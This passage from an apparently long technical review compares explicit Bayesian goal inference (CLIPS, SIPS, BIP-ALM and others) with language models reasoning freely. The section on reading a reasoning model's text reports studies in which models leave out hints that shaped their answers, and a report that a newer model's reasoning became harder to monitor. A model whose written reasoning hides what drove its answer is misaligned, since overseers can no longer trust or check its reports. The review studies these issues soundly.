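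A low β is also ambiguous. The person may want something that isn't on the list, they may be careless, or the system may be wrong about how they plan.

### People with habits

Sometimes the true goal is among the candidates, but the model of how people pursue it is wrong, as when someone habitually opens the left-hand cupboard while thinking.

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who leaves home for either a grocery shop to the northeast or an office to the southeast. Two equally short routes lead to the shop, and the person nearly always takes the one that starts north, because it passes a park. One morning they start east. If a recogniser assumes only that people take efficient routes, this is equally consistent with both destinations. A recogniser that also accounted for the person's preference for the park route would favour the office. If the person starts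 east on 10% of trips to the shop and 50% of trips to the office, and makes both trips equally often, the probability that they are going to the office is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83.

No value of β produces this answer, because the two routes have equal cost and the Boltzmann rule therefore gives them equal probability.

GRAIL learns from demonstrations how an agent behaves when pursuing each goal, then scores a new path by how closely each learned pattern predicts it. In a simulated version of the story, it always recognised the goal from the first 20% to 40% of each path, giving it the maximum F1 score of 1. (F1 combines precision with the share of cases found.) A method that learned by trial and error how valuable each move was for each goal, and applied a rule like Boltzmann's, scored between 0.3 and 0.5, no better than chance.

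The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the simulated agent had the same habit in the demonstrations and the test, and the researchers chose a case in which efficiency alone couldn't help identify the goal. GRAIL's advantage was smaller in other cases. When the agent made needless turns before each move and there were six possible goals, the best version of GRAIL scored 0.84 with 30% of the path visible, compared with 0.57 for the method that assumed efficiency. When the agent took the shortest path and only 10% was visible, that method did slightly better than GRAIL with two or four goals.

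GRAIL still compares the goals one by one, as inverse planning does, but it drops the assumption about how people plan. This suggests that a hybrid system could keep its explicit comparison and replace the Boltzmann rule with learned behaviour wherever it has enough examples. However, GRAIL needs demonstrations for every goal and can't recognise a goal outside its list, whereas an inverse planner can compute a likelihood for a new goal without demonstrations of it.

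### Behaviour alone can't separate wants from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that no amount of observation would reveal both what a person wants and how they fall short of it.

They describe a person by two things. The reward function R states how good each action is for them in each situation, and the planner p turns R into behaviour. Here "planner" means the person's own way of deciding, with all its flaws. What an observer can learn is the policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The observer then has to find a pair for which:

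p(R) = π

Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. They may prefer tea and choose what they prefer. They may prefer coffee but reliably choose whatever they like least. Or they may have no preference and drink tea out of habit. All three explanations predict tea every time, so observing more of these choices can't distinguish between them. In general, any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough.

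The usual way out of such problems is Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and argue that it doesn't help. One reason is easy to state. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p that does with a reward R what p would do with −R. Then:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

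So a person with the opposite desires and the opposite way of choosing would behave identically, and the program that describes them needs only two extra minus signs. Occam's razor therefore does little to help us distinguish someone who wants a thing from someone who wants to avoid it and always fails.

The simplest explanations also tend to be empty ones. "This person wants to do exactly whatever they do" requires only a description of their behaviour. A sensible account, in which they want to be healthy but give in to biscuits at night, has to describe the same behaviour and also mark which parts of it are mistakes, so it is usually longer. (This part of the argument is less than a strict proof, since the length of a program depends on the programming language, and it holds only for languages that are reasonable in a sense nobody has managed to define.)

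An assistant that assumes nothing about a person's rationality therefore can't limit the harm it might do. Whatever it does, its regret (the value lost by not acting in the best way) is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

Inverse planning assumes some rationality, and the result shows that this assumption has to come from outside the data, not that inverse planning fails. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. Neither more computation nor a bigger network trained on behaviour alone can replace them.

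Speech has this problem too, since talking is also behaviour. "I'd like some tea" is evidence of wanting tea only if people usually ask for what they want. But that is a reasonable assumption for CLIPS to use, and a request then helps to distinguish a want from a habit.

### Better assumptions about mistakes

Using a range of values for β, as CLIPS does, is the easiest improvement, and it's enough for people who are merely careless. For systematic mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann point to work by Evans and colleagues, who built specific planning errors into the model and inferred them together with the person's preferences. The errors included looking only a short way ahead and giving too much weight to immediate rewards.

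The person with the biscuits opens the tin every night, so a Boltzmann model assigns a higher and higher probability to their wanting biscuits. If they also put the tin on the highest shelf every morning, that model has to treat this as a mistake or as serving a separate goal. A model that allows for temptation can explain both actions as those of someone who wants to eat fewer biscuits but gives too much weight to the pleasure of eating one now. This inference is possible only because someone included temptation in the model.

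A language model may be a good source of such possibilities. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must share many normative assumptions. A language model is trained on a great deal of human writing, which is full of these judgements. It could propose that a person is tired, tempted or following a routine, and the program could then test how well each proposal explains what the person did. The system would still assume that the judgements in the text are sound, which the person's behaviour can't confirm.

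By the same reasoning, a language model on its own might handle habits and missing goals better than a hybrid system with a short list of goals and a Boltzmann rule. When somebody pours vinegar into a kettle, the language model isn't limited to choosing between tea and soup. The studies of goal recognition and belief attribution didn't test whether it would actually recognize that neither goal fits.

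### Testing one language model both ways

Most comparisons in this field change the language model and the method at the same time. For example, AutoToM used GPT-4o, while the reasoning models it was compared with ran without explicit inference, so the results can't show what explicit inference would add to a reasoning model.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is about planning rather than goals. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-27B which facts can ever become true in a PDDL domain. The model answered 56.9% of questions correctly when it reasoned in writing, 35.4% when it wrote a program to list every reachable state, and 70.0% when the researchers gave it a correct and complete list.

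Most of the failures came from programs that described the problem wrongly or listed the wrong states. The model's program produced a correct list for 325 of the benchmark's 1,040 questions, and all 325 were answered correctly. Accuracy was lower with an incomplete list than with no list, and a list altered to support a wrong answer reduced accuracy by almost 23 percentage points. A complete list made no real difference on landmark questions, with 52.3% correct compared with 53.8% for reasoning alone.

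The explicit calculation was thus highly reliable when it had the right problem, but the language model often failed to provide it. A hybrid system whose language model writes the planning domain would face the same risk. Larger and newer models may write better programs. However, Huang and colleagues found that models up to this size improved little with scale on questions about reachability and landmarks, so language models reasoning without explicit calculation may not catch up quickly.

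A similar experiment on goal inference would settle much of the dispute, but no published study seems to have run it with a leading model from 2026. The experiment would compare a language model that infers goals by reasoning freely with the same model supplying goals, likelihoods or a planning domain to an explicit inference program. Both versions would use the same total number of tokens. Researchers would also test both with a correct domain file written by a person, to separate translation errors from inference errors.

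The tasks would have to include changes that can't have appeared in the model's training data. Researchers could replace "key" and "door" with invented words, or let keys open only doors of a different colour. They could leave the true goal off the list and allow "none of these" as an answer, or have the person follow a habit that takes no extra effort but misleads an observer. The score should be the probability each version assigns to the true goal, so that neither can raise its score by returning a long list.

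If explicit inference makes the system more robust, the hybrid version should lose less accuracy than the free-reasoning version when the names and rules change. If both versions lose about the same amount with the language model's own translation, but only the free-reasoning version loses that much with the correct domain file, the weakness is in the translation. If free reasoning does better when the person's goal is missing from the list or the person acts out of habit, designers should use the language model to look for errors in the list of goals and the Boltzmann rule before they trust the posterior.

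## Whether people can inspect and correct these systems

People need to see a system's list of goals or its choice rule to check it. A hybrid system such as CLIPS stores every goal it considers, along with each goal's current probability. A person can already see how much each action and sentence mattered, because each has its own likelihood. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also hoped to add clarifying questions in a "white-box, interpretable manner".

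### Tracing a wrong conclusion to its cause

A convenient unit for this is the weight of evidence, which the statistician I. J. Good defined as the logarithm of a ratio of likelihoods:

weight of evidence = log [P(observation | goal 1) / P(observation | goal 2)]

A positive weight favours goal 1 and a negative one favours goal 2. Because likelihoods multiply, their logarithms add, so the log of the posterior odds is the log of the prior odds plus all the weights.

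In the two-goal example, the person stepped left and asked for the red key, and the system gave goal 1 a probability of 0.60. Suppose they actually want goal 2. The first column of figures shows how the system reached its conclusion, using natural logarithms:

| | Original map | Corrected map |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0 | 0 |
| Step to the left | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Request for the red key | −1.6 | −1.6 |
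| Total | +0.4 | −1.5 |
| Probability of goal 1 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The request supports the correct goal, so the step must be the problem. Someone looking at the room can see that a chair missing from the system's map blocks the direct path to the right. Stepping right therefore costs 4 more than the planner calculated, whichever goal the person has. With the chair on the map, the person would step left with probability 0.998 under goal 1 and 0.88 under goal 2, so the step barely helps distinguish the goals. Goal 2 now has a probability of 0.82, with no other change to the calculation.

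The table doesn't show which number is wrong, though. Identifying it took someone who knew what the person wanted and could see the chair. Halving β, the reliability parameter, would also have produced the right answer, by cutting the weight of the step to +1.0 and the probability of goal 1 to 0.35. But the system would then discount all of this person's movements, including the informative ones, and the chair would still be missing from the map.

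It is also easy to summarise the numbers badly. Alshehri, Miller and Vered (2023), in *Explainable Goal Recognition*, describe a program that explains a goal recogniser's conclusion by naming the step with the highest score. In their example, an agent crosses a grid towards one of three goals. The scores for goal 2 over goal 1 after steps five to eight are 0.28, 0.51, 0.69 and 0.85, so the program names step eight. However, each score compares the goals' probabilities after all the steps so far, which means that it includes the earlier evidence. Taken separately, the four steps added 0.28, 0.23, 0.18 and 0.16. Step five, where the agent turned away from goal 1, was the most informative for that comparison. (The program does name step five in answer to "Why not goal 1?", because it answers that kind of question with the lowest score.)

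### What the numbers leave unexplained

The weight of −1.6 for the request comes entirely from the plans, and anyone can see from them why a red key is more useful for goal 2. The language model's score for the sentence comes with no reasons, but it is the same under both goals, so it cancels out.

It wouldn't cancel if the goals led to different commands. Suppose the person says "Can you get the red one?", and one plan involves handing over a red key while the other involves unlocking a red door. The result then depends directly on two unexplained scores. A person could reword the sentence and see how the scores change, but would learn only that the wording matters.

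Translation errors are harder to notice because the computation after them is formally correct. A planner will report an undeclared object, but most mistakes are of other kinds. In Balyo and colleagues' test with game testers' goals, the six language models got about 34 of 540 answers wrong. Only one answer had invalid syntax, so a syntax check would have missed nearly every error. In about half of the wrong answers, the model wrote a PDDL goal for a wish that the game's domain file could not express. Such a goal looks normal to someone who doesn't compare it with the original request.

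The problem was worse when the language model had to describe the starting state as well as the goal. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) found that 96.1% of GPT-4o's problem files had valid syntax and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right problem. For about seven files in ten, a planner would have found a plan for the wrong task. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones probably do better. But *Planetarium* could count these errors only because it compared each file with a correct one, which a helper at the dinner table wouldn't have.

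The names of variables can mislead too. A system might have a variable called "believes the bowls are in the left-hand cupboard" and observe someone who habitually opens that cupboard while thinking. The variable's probability rises each time they open it, so the variable tracks a habit rather than a belief. If a program does all the arithmetic, renaming the variable "x7" would not change the result.

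A better check is to change what the person could have seen and find out whether the variable and the predicted actions change too. Tsvilodub and colleagues needed hundreds of examples to run this kind of test on a network. In a hybrid system, a tester can simply set the variable to another value.

Finally, when a system writes a new model for every case, a person has to check each one. A single review of the rules in CLIPS's domain file covers all 30 of its puzzles, but with Zhang and colleagues' AutoToM, checking the model of the florist doesn't show whether the model of the chef is right. If each check takes five minutes, a helper that writes 100 models a day needs more than eight hours of checking. A restricted language such as memo might shorten each check, and automatic tests can catch some cases of likelihood hacking, but neither can confirm that a model fits the person it describes.

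### How much each design leaves opaque

The table runs from the least opaque design to the most opaque:

| Design | What a person can read and change | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written model (CLIPS) | Goals, rules, costs and the likelihood of each movement | The score for each sentence |
| Proposed hypotheses (OPEN) | The current list and the probability or weight of each item | Why the language model listed these items and left out others |
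| Written model (NIPE) | Every line of the model, for one case at a time | Why the language model described the situation this way |
| Language model estimates every probability (LAIP, AutoToM) | The hypotheses, the structure and the arithmetic | Every estimate that enters the arithmetic |

The order of the two middle rows is debatable. A programmer can check a written model line by line, whereas reading a list doesn't reveal what is missing from it. But a mistake in the written model can distort every likelihood, and the model changes from case to case, while OPEN's list stays the same for the whole conversation. A reader who thinks a weight of 1.5 for science is too high could lower it if the system offered a way to do so.

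Even the last design has some advantage over a bare answer. Zhang and colleagues could trace AutoToM's mistake about Kofi's soup to the assumption that he had seen the tomato paste, though they couldn't see why the language model had made it. They were the system's developers, so the example doesn't show that an ordinary user would have found the faulty assumption.

### Reading a reasoning model's text instead

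*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) argues that systems based on pattern recognition can't explain the reasoning behind their predictions about people. Reasoning models complicate this claim because they write out their reasoning at length, usually in a form much easier to read than PDDL. But the written reasoning may not reflect what determined the answer, and the mismatched explanations in the goal recognition study are a reason to worry about this.

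To test whether a model's written reasoning shows what led to its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

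Young (2026) ran the test in *Lie to Me* on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method predicted the rate better than model size did. The overall rate was 53.9% for hints about what the user thinks, which seem the most relevant to an assistant. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who sees only the answer would miss most of them.

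These percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Faithfulness and monitorability may also be declining. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2026 result in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

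None of these tests involved inferring goals. Incomplete reasoning can still be useful, since a text that mentions the vinegar in the kettle may alert a reader to a goal that a hybrid system never listed.

A hybrid system calculates its posterior from explicit factors, so a reader can see every factor that changed it. But a hint can still distort the language model's estimates of those factors. Suppose the description given to LAIP includes a housemate's remark, "I bet she wants soup." The language model might then overestimate how strongly reaching for a bowl points to soup. A reader would see that the bowl counted heavily, but not that the remark was the reason. Explicit inference thus confines the problem to separate estimates, where it is easier to locate. CLIPS limits the problem further, because its language model scores a sentence against a command and isn't given a description of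 the person.

### Whether people find more errors when they see the probabilities

The closest user study did not use a language model. Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, showed 280 people the paths of ships on a map. Participants judged which of three ports each ship was heading for and whether the coast guard should intercept it. One group had no help, a second saw a goal recogniser's probabilities, and a third also saw the strongest evidence for and against each conclusion. The fourth saw all of this plus counterfactuals, which described what the ship would have done if it had had a different goal.

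People who saw only the probabilities were significantly worse at judging the destination than people with no help. Alshehri and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance, in which people accept the recogniser's output when it is wrong. Showing the evidence without counterfactuals increased over-reliance, and adding the counterfactuals brought it down again. The group with counterfactuals did much better than the group with only probabilities, but its lead over people with no help wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.1). The explanations also made people slower.

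The four groups did about equally well on the decision about the coast guard, but the group with counterfactuals trusted the recogniser more than the other two groups that used it. This is a poor outcome for a tool meant to help people catch mistakes, because the higher trust did not come with better decisions.

One participant did notice that the recogniser had rated it certain that a ship had entered a prohibited area, although the ship's path had avoided it. In an earlier experiment with 65 people and a box-pushing game, those who saw explanations predicted the player's goal better than those who saw only the recogniser's output. But people could not correct the recogniser in either experiment.

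No published study appears to have tested whether people find or fix more errors in a hybrid system when they can see its goal posterior. The claim that they do is inferred from how these systems are designed, and the ship study suggests that displaying probabilities may not be enough.

A suitable test could borrow from robotics. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses data from 120 people who each watched a robot put shapes into matching holes 64 times and could step in at any time. The researchers planned the robot's movements in advance and sometimes sent it to the wrong hole, so they knew which trials needed correction.

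The new study would do the same with a household helper. Researchers would plant known errors, such as a chair missing from the map, a mistranslated request or a goal left off the list. All participants would supervise the same system making the same mistakes. One group would see only what the helper does, and a second would also see a reasoning model's written account of the person's goal. A third would see the posterior, and a fourth would see how much weight each action and sentence received and could change the parts of the system that produce those weights.

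The planted errors should be rare for some participants and common for others. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) sets out the hypothesis that people are more likely to miss a necessary correction when a robot is usually competent. The same could apply to a good helper, since it would usually be right.

Researchers would count the false alarms and the errors people catch before the helper acts, and measure the time spent. They would also leave each correction in place for the next ten tasks. Adding the chair to the map should improve the help from then on, but lowering β might fix the first task and make the later ones worse.

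## Scaling to more goals, longer tasks and larger models

A person can check a list of four gems, and a planner can work out how to reach each one, but neither is practical with thousands of goals. The experiments with CLIPS never had more than twelve possible goals, so they don't show how well explicit inference would work for everything a person might want in a kitchen.

### How the cost of exact inference grows

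CLIPS keeps a separate hypothesis for every combination of goal, reliability β and action costs. In the puzzle that makes 4 × 33 × 4 = 528 hypotheses, and the program updates the weight of each one at every step. It also refines the plans behind them as the situation changes. (In principle, hypotheses that differ only in β can share a plan, because β affects only how reliably the person follows it.)

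Interpreting speech requires more computation. A command names up to three of the salient actions in a plan, so a plan with six such actions allows up to 41 commands (6 + 15 + 20), and a plan with twenty allows up to 1,350. The language model must score the sentence against each distinct command. The assistant then calculates the expected cost of each available action under every hypothesis to choose how to help.

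This is manageable for four gems, but not when a goal is a combination of things. Suppose a person might want any of ten items on the table. Excluding the empty table, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations. Each needs its own plan, because the best way to fetch plates and forks together isn't simply the best way to fetch each, one after the other. If each plan takes a tenth of a second to compute, one update takes about 102 seconds, which is too slow to keep up with what the person is doing.

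An eleventh item would double the work. If the person might want up to four of each of the ten items, there would be 5¹⁰ − 1 = 9,765,624 goals, and a single update would take about eleven days.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that enumeration "breaks down once the space of possible goals, plans, and commands grows sufficiently large". They used it because their tests were small enough and it avoids the random variation of sampling. For larger problems, they suggest sequential Monte Carlo, along with a language model that proposes likely commands so that the program doesn't have to list them all.

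The total computation is roughly the number of goals multiplied by the computation needed to plan for each one. Language models that propose goals reduce the number of goals, and an older algorithm from the same group reduces the planning computation per goal.

### SIPS: planning only a little way ahead

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced sequential inverse plan search (SIPS), which CLIPS builds on. Many earlier methods worked out the best action in every possible situation, for every goal, before the person had moved. That would mean covering about 100,000 situations in the Doors, Keys & Gems puzzle and about 10³⁰ in a test about attacks on computer servers.

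SIPS avoids this by assuming that people don't plan that far ahead either. In its model, a person searches for a while, follows a partial plan to the most promising situation they found, and then searches again. The length of each search is random. With the settings in the main experiments, it averages about 38 situations. The observer then works as follows:

1. It draws a sample of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it.
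2. When the person acts, it adjusts each hypothesis's weight by how well the plan predicted the result.
3. If a plan has run out, it extends that plan. Otherwise it does no new planning.
4. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it copies the likely ones and drops the unlikely ones.

An optional step can bring back a goal that the program dropped too early or revise a plan from the point where the person departed from it.

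The researchers compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a Boltzmann-rational policy for each goal in advance. Accuracy here is the share of problems in which the true goal ranked first after three quarters of the person's actions.

| Test | Possible goals | SIPS: start-up (s) | SIPS: each further step (s) | SIPS: average per step (s) | Baseline: average per step (s) | SIPS accuracy | Baseline accuracy |
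|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 13.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 154 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Block Words | 5 | 20.8 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 64 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Server attacks | 20 | 375 | 6.6 | 28 | 1,069 | 0.87 | 0.05 |

In the three larger tests, SIPS was between 15 and 180 times faster than the baseline that computes everything in advance. In Taxi, which has only 125 situations, the baseline was quicker and more accurate. The baseline is weak in the larger tests, though, because the researchers often stopped its calculation before it finished. With gems and servers, it did no better than chance. A second baseline received the person's whole path in advance, so it knew which situations mattered. It was faster than SIPS with words and servers, and it always ranked the right server attack first by this point. No real observer could have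 that information, but the result suggests that much of the computing time comes from not knowing which situations matter.

SIPS reduces the computation needed for each goal, but the total still grows with the number of goals. The researchers used ten hypotheses per goal, so the ten-item table would start with 10,230 hypotheses. Each further step averaged between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds per goal. At that rate, 1,023 goals would take four to ten minutes per step on the same computer. Faster hardware would help, but adding an item or two to the table would cancel the gain.

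Assuming limited planning also seems to make the inferences more like people's. In one puzzle, the agent picks up a key, then turns back for a second key that it needs for the blue gem. When it turned back, people switched their guess about its goal to the blue gem. The Boltzmann baseline still rated the yellow gem more likely, because it treats undoing a move as fairly ordinary noise. Over ten such paths, the average judgment of eight people correlated at 0.89 with SIPS's posteriors and at 0.51 with the baseline's. This was only a pilot study, but it suggests that a model of the person that needs less computation isn't necessarily worse.

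Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list the fixed, finite set of goals as a limitation. The later Block Words method removed this limitation by proposing words as possible goals as the tower grew.

### AssistanceZero: learning instead of enumerating

Another approach is to train a network to predict the goal without listing the possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in a game based on Minecraft, in which a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the blueprint. The building area has 11 × 10 × 10 = 1,100 positions, and each can hold one of ten types of block, including air. The researchers estimate that there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

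Their system, AssistanceZero, uses no language model, and the person and the assistant can't talk. It still has an explicit planner, so it provides evidence about whether explicit planning can cope with a huge goal space. From everything that has happened so far, its network predicts four things:

- which type of block belongs at each position in the finished house
- what the person will do next
- which actions are worth trying
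- how much reward to expect from the current situation.

The planner uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions. It draws the person's moves from the second prediction and estimates the reward of each action from the first. A correct action, such as placing a block where it belongs, earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.

The first prediction makes the goal space manageable because the network gives ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers in all, rather than one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. Because each block earns its reward separately, these numbers are enough to calculate the expected reward of the next action. If a position should hold stone with probability 0.7 and stay empty with probability 0.3, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, whatever the rest of the house looks like.

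However, separate probabilities don't show which blocks go together. A roof that will be either all stone or all wood gets the same probabilities as a random mixture of the two. The network can partly make up for this by predicting again after every action, so placing one stone block changes its predictions for the whole roof.

The researchers first tested AssistanceZero with a simulated person on houses that it hadn't seen in training. They compared it with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that learns from rewards without planning ahead:

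| Assistant | House completed (%) | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
| PPO, best version | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |
| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80.2 | 158 | 27.3 |

PPO mostly learned to do nothing, because nearly every block it placed early in training was wrong and doing nothing avoided the penalty. Training PPO to predict the goal too didn't solve the problem. AssistanceZero probably did better because it learned to predict the house separately and used that prediction to plan.

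The last row is the most surprising. Removing the search during the test made no difference, so the network had already learned what the search could add. This supports the same middle position as the flight experiments, where a network learned from an explicit model and then worked without it. Most of the computation needed for inference moves into training, which took about 8 million simulated steps.

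AssistanceZero also did far better than assistants trained by imitation, building 26% of the house in the same test. One of those assistants learned to predict what a builder would do next, much as autocomplete does, and built 2.3%. Another received further training on recordings of an expert helper and built 2.9%. But it had only nine recorded sessions of expert help, so this is weak evidence about how imitation would do with plenty of data.

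Sixteen people then built a house alone, with the expert-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the expert-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed other blocks with the same mistake.

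The assistant's helpfulness also depended on which simulated person it trained with. The researchers tried eight, including one that approximates Boltzmann rationality. It finished 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. It was also the worst of the eight at predicting people's actions. Assistants trained with it or with another reward-maximising model were the least helpful. The best simulated people combined imitation of real builders with some planning.

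The figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ overstates the task's difficulty. The assistant never has to identify the whole house, because it earns credit for each block and can undo most mistakes. In the gem puzzle, by contrast, opening the wrong door can use up the only key. The training and test houses also came from the same collection, so the network had learned what houses generally look like, but that training would not cover someone building a bridge.

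### BIP-ALM: a language model in place of the planner

A system can also keep its explicit comparison of goals and use a trained language model only to replace the planner, as BIP-ALM does. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents BIP-ALM along with the MMToM-QA benchmark, which has 600 questions about 134 simulated videos. The videos average 36 actions each, and a written description adds details that the camera misses.

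Every question offers two answers, such as "Mary wants the bag of chips" and "Mary wants the condiment bottle". BIP-ALM turns the video and text into symbols and treats each answer as a hypothesis about a goal and a belief. With equal priors, it compares them like this:

P(hypothesis 1 | actions) / P(hypothesis 2 | actions) = [product over all steps of P(action | goal 1, belief) / P(action | goal 2, belief)] × P(belief 1 | what the person saw) / P(belief 2 | what the person saw)

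The structure of this calculation is fixed. A planner would normally supply the probability of each action, which takes the most computation. BIP-ALM instead estimates how probable the action is, given the situation, goal and belief, using a language model with 6 or 7 billion parameters fine-tuned on 1,000 other simulated videos.

This worked well on a type of question that GPT-4V answered correctly only 4% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. In one example, Mary opens a cabinet that contains a bag of chips and closes it without taking anything, so she probably doesn't want the chips. Jin and colleagues suspect that GPT-4V treated only the objects in the opened container as possible goals. (A similar mistake may explain why reasoning models scored below chance on the goal questions in the AutoToM experiments.) BIP-ALM estimates how likely someone who wants chips would be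 to close the cabinet, and its better version got 72% of these questions right.

On the whole benchmark, BIP-ALM scored 75.3% with the 6-billion-parameter model and 76.7% with the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4V and 93.0% for people. On the text alone, the smaller model scored 50.7% by itself and 71.7% inside BIP-ALM. Training explains some of that difference, because it used the same simulator as the test, while GPT-4V had no such training. But Jin and colleagues report that small models did better than GPT-4 inside BIP-ALM even without fine-tuning, so the explicit calculation must have helped too.

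BIP-ALM replaces a search with a quick estimate, but it still needs one estimate for each pair of goal and action. Two goals and 36 actions require 72 estimates. The ten-item table, with 1,023 possible goals, would require 36,828. The benchmark provides no evidence about how accuracy holds up with more goals, because each question has only two answers, one of which is always right.

### Steering a large model with a small one

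BIP-ALM's language models were small by 2024 standards, and larger ones might give better likelihoods. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of up to 405 billion parameters, using almost the same Bayesian calculation.

Fine-tuning a model that large is expensive, so they trained a small model on the simulator and used it to correct a large one. If L is the large model, E the small model after training and N the same small model before training, the corrected likelihood is:

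P(action) = L(action) × E(action) / N(action), rescaled so that the probabilities of all actions sum to 1

The ratio E/N measures how training changed the small model's probability for an action. Suppose someone wants wine and can either open a cabinet or walk past it, and the large model gives each action a probability of 0.5. Training raised the small model's probability for opening the cabinet from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowered its probability for walking past from 0.6 to 0.2. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 for opening the cabinet and 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.17 for walking past, so the corrected probability of opening the cabinet is 1 / 1.17 = 0.86.

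These are the percentages of correct answers on MMToM-QA for the Llama 3.1 family, with equal weight for each of the seven types of question:

| Parameters | Without training | Fine-tuned directly | Steered by a trained 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 65.2 | 75.7 | – |
| 70 billion | 66.6 | 71.9 | 79.4 |
| 405 billion | 69.4 | – | 81.3 |

All of these results use the Bayesian calculation. Making the untrained model fifty times larger added 4 points, while training the smallest model added more than 10. Training the 70-billion-parameter model directly worked less well than training the small one. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of finding good settings for the larger model. Steering avoided this problem and gave the best results. A controller with 4 billion parameters scored about 78.5%, nearly as high as the one with 8 billion.

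Zhang and colleagues argue that the improvement from 70 to 405 billion parameters shows that the benefits of size haven't yet levelled off. That seems optimistic, because the gain with steering is 1.9 points, little more than the sampling error for 600 questions. Llama 3.3, a newer model with 70 billion parameters, also scored 82.0% with steering, slightly above the 405-billion-parameter model.

On the questions about opening and closing a container, the untrained models scored 23%, 16% and 21%, in order of size, so even the largest made the same mistake as GPT-4V. Bayes' rule didn't correct this because the likelihoods themselves were wrong. Steering raised the largest model's score to 76.5%. On the other six question types, the untrained 405-billion-parameter model averaged 77%, about the same as the trained 8-billion-parameter one. A larger model could therefore replace much of the training,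 but it didn't correct the mistake on the container questions.

The best system also kept most of its accuracy in five unfamiliar settings, including a medieval castle and outer space, with scores from 79.7% to 80.5%.

### Longer tasks

Long tasks create a different problem from long lists of goals, because small errors in the likelihoods compound. If a language model overestimates the likelihood of every action by 10% under one of two equally likely goals, then after 36 actions the odds in favour of that goal are 1.1³⁶ ≈ 31 to 1, a probability of 0.97, without any real evidence. AutoToM's accuracy on this benchmark fell when it used every step, which fits this explanation.

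Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of task length on planning rather than goal inference, using household tasks with increasing numbers of steps. The smaller Llama models and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, lost accuracy as the tasks got longer, while the largest Llama model maintained its accuracy. This is a reason to try a large model for the likelihoods, but it doesn't show that the Bayesian method works on longer tasks.

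Some of the benchmark's questions do depend on a longer history. In these, a person passes a container early on and never returns to it, despite not having found what they want, so they probably don't think it is in there. The steered 405-billion-parameter model got 93% of these right, and the untrained 8-billion-parameter model got 91%. The Bayesian calculation can evidently use an old clue, and model size makes little difference. But a video with 36 actions is still short compared with an afternoon of cooking.

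### What the calculation costs to run

With a handful of hypotheses, explicit inference doesn't seem to take more compute than one call to a reasoning model. AutoToM used about 10,000 tokens per question, roughly as many as GPT-OSS-20B wrote per problem in the landmark study. The tasks differ, and a large model uses more compute per token than a small one, so the figures only show that the amounts of compute are of the same order.

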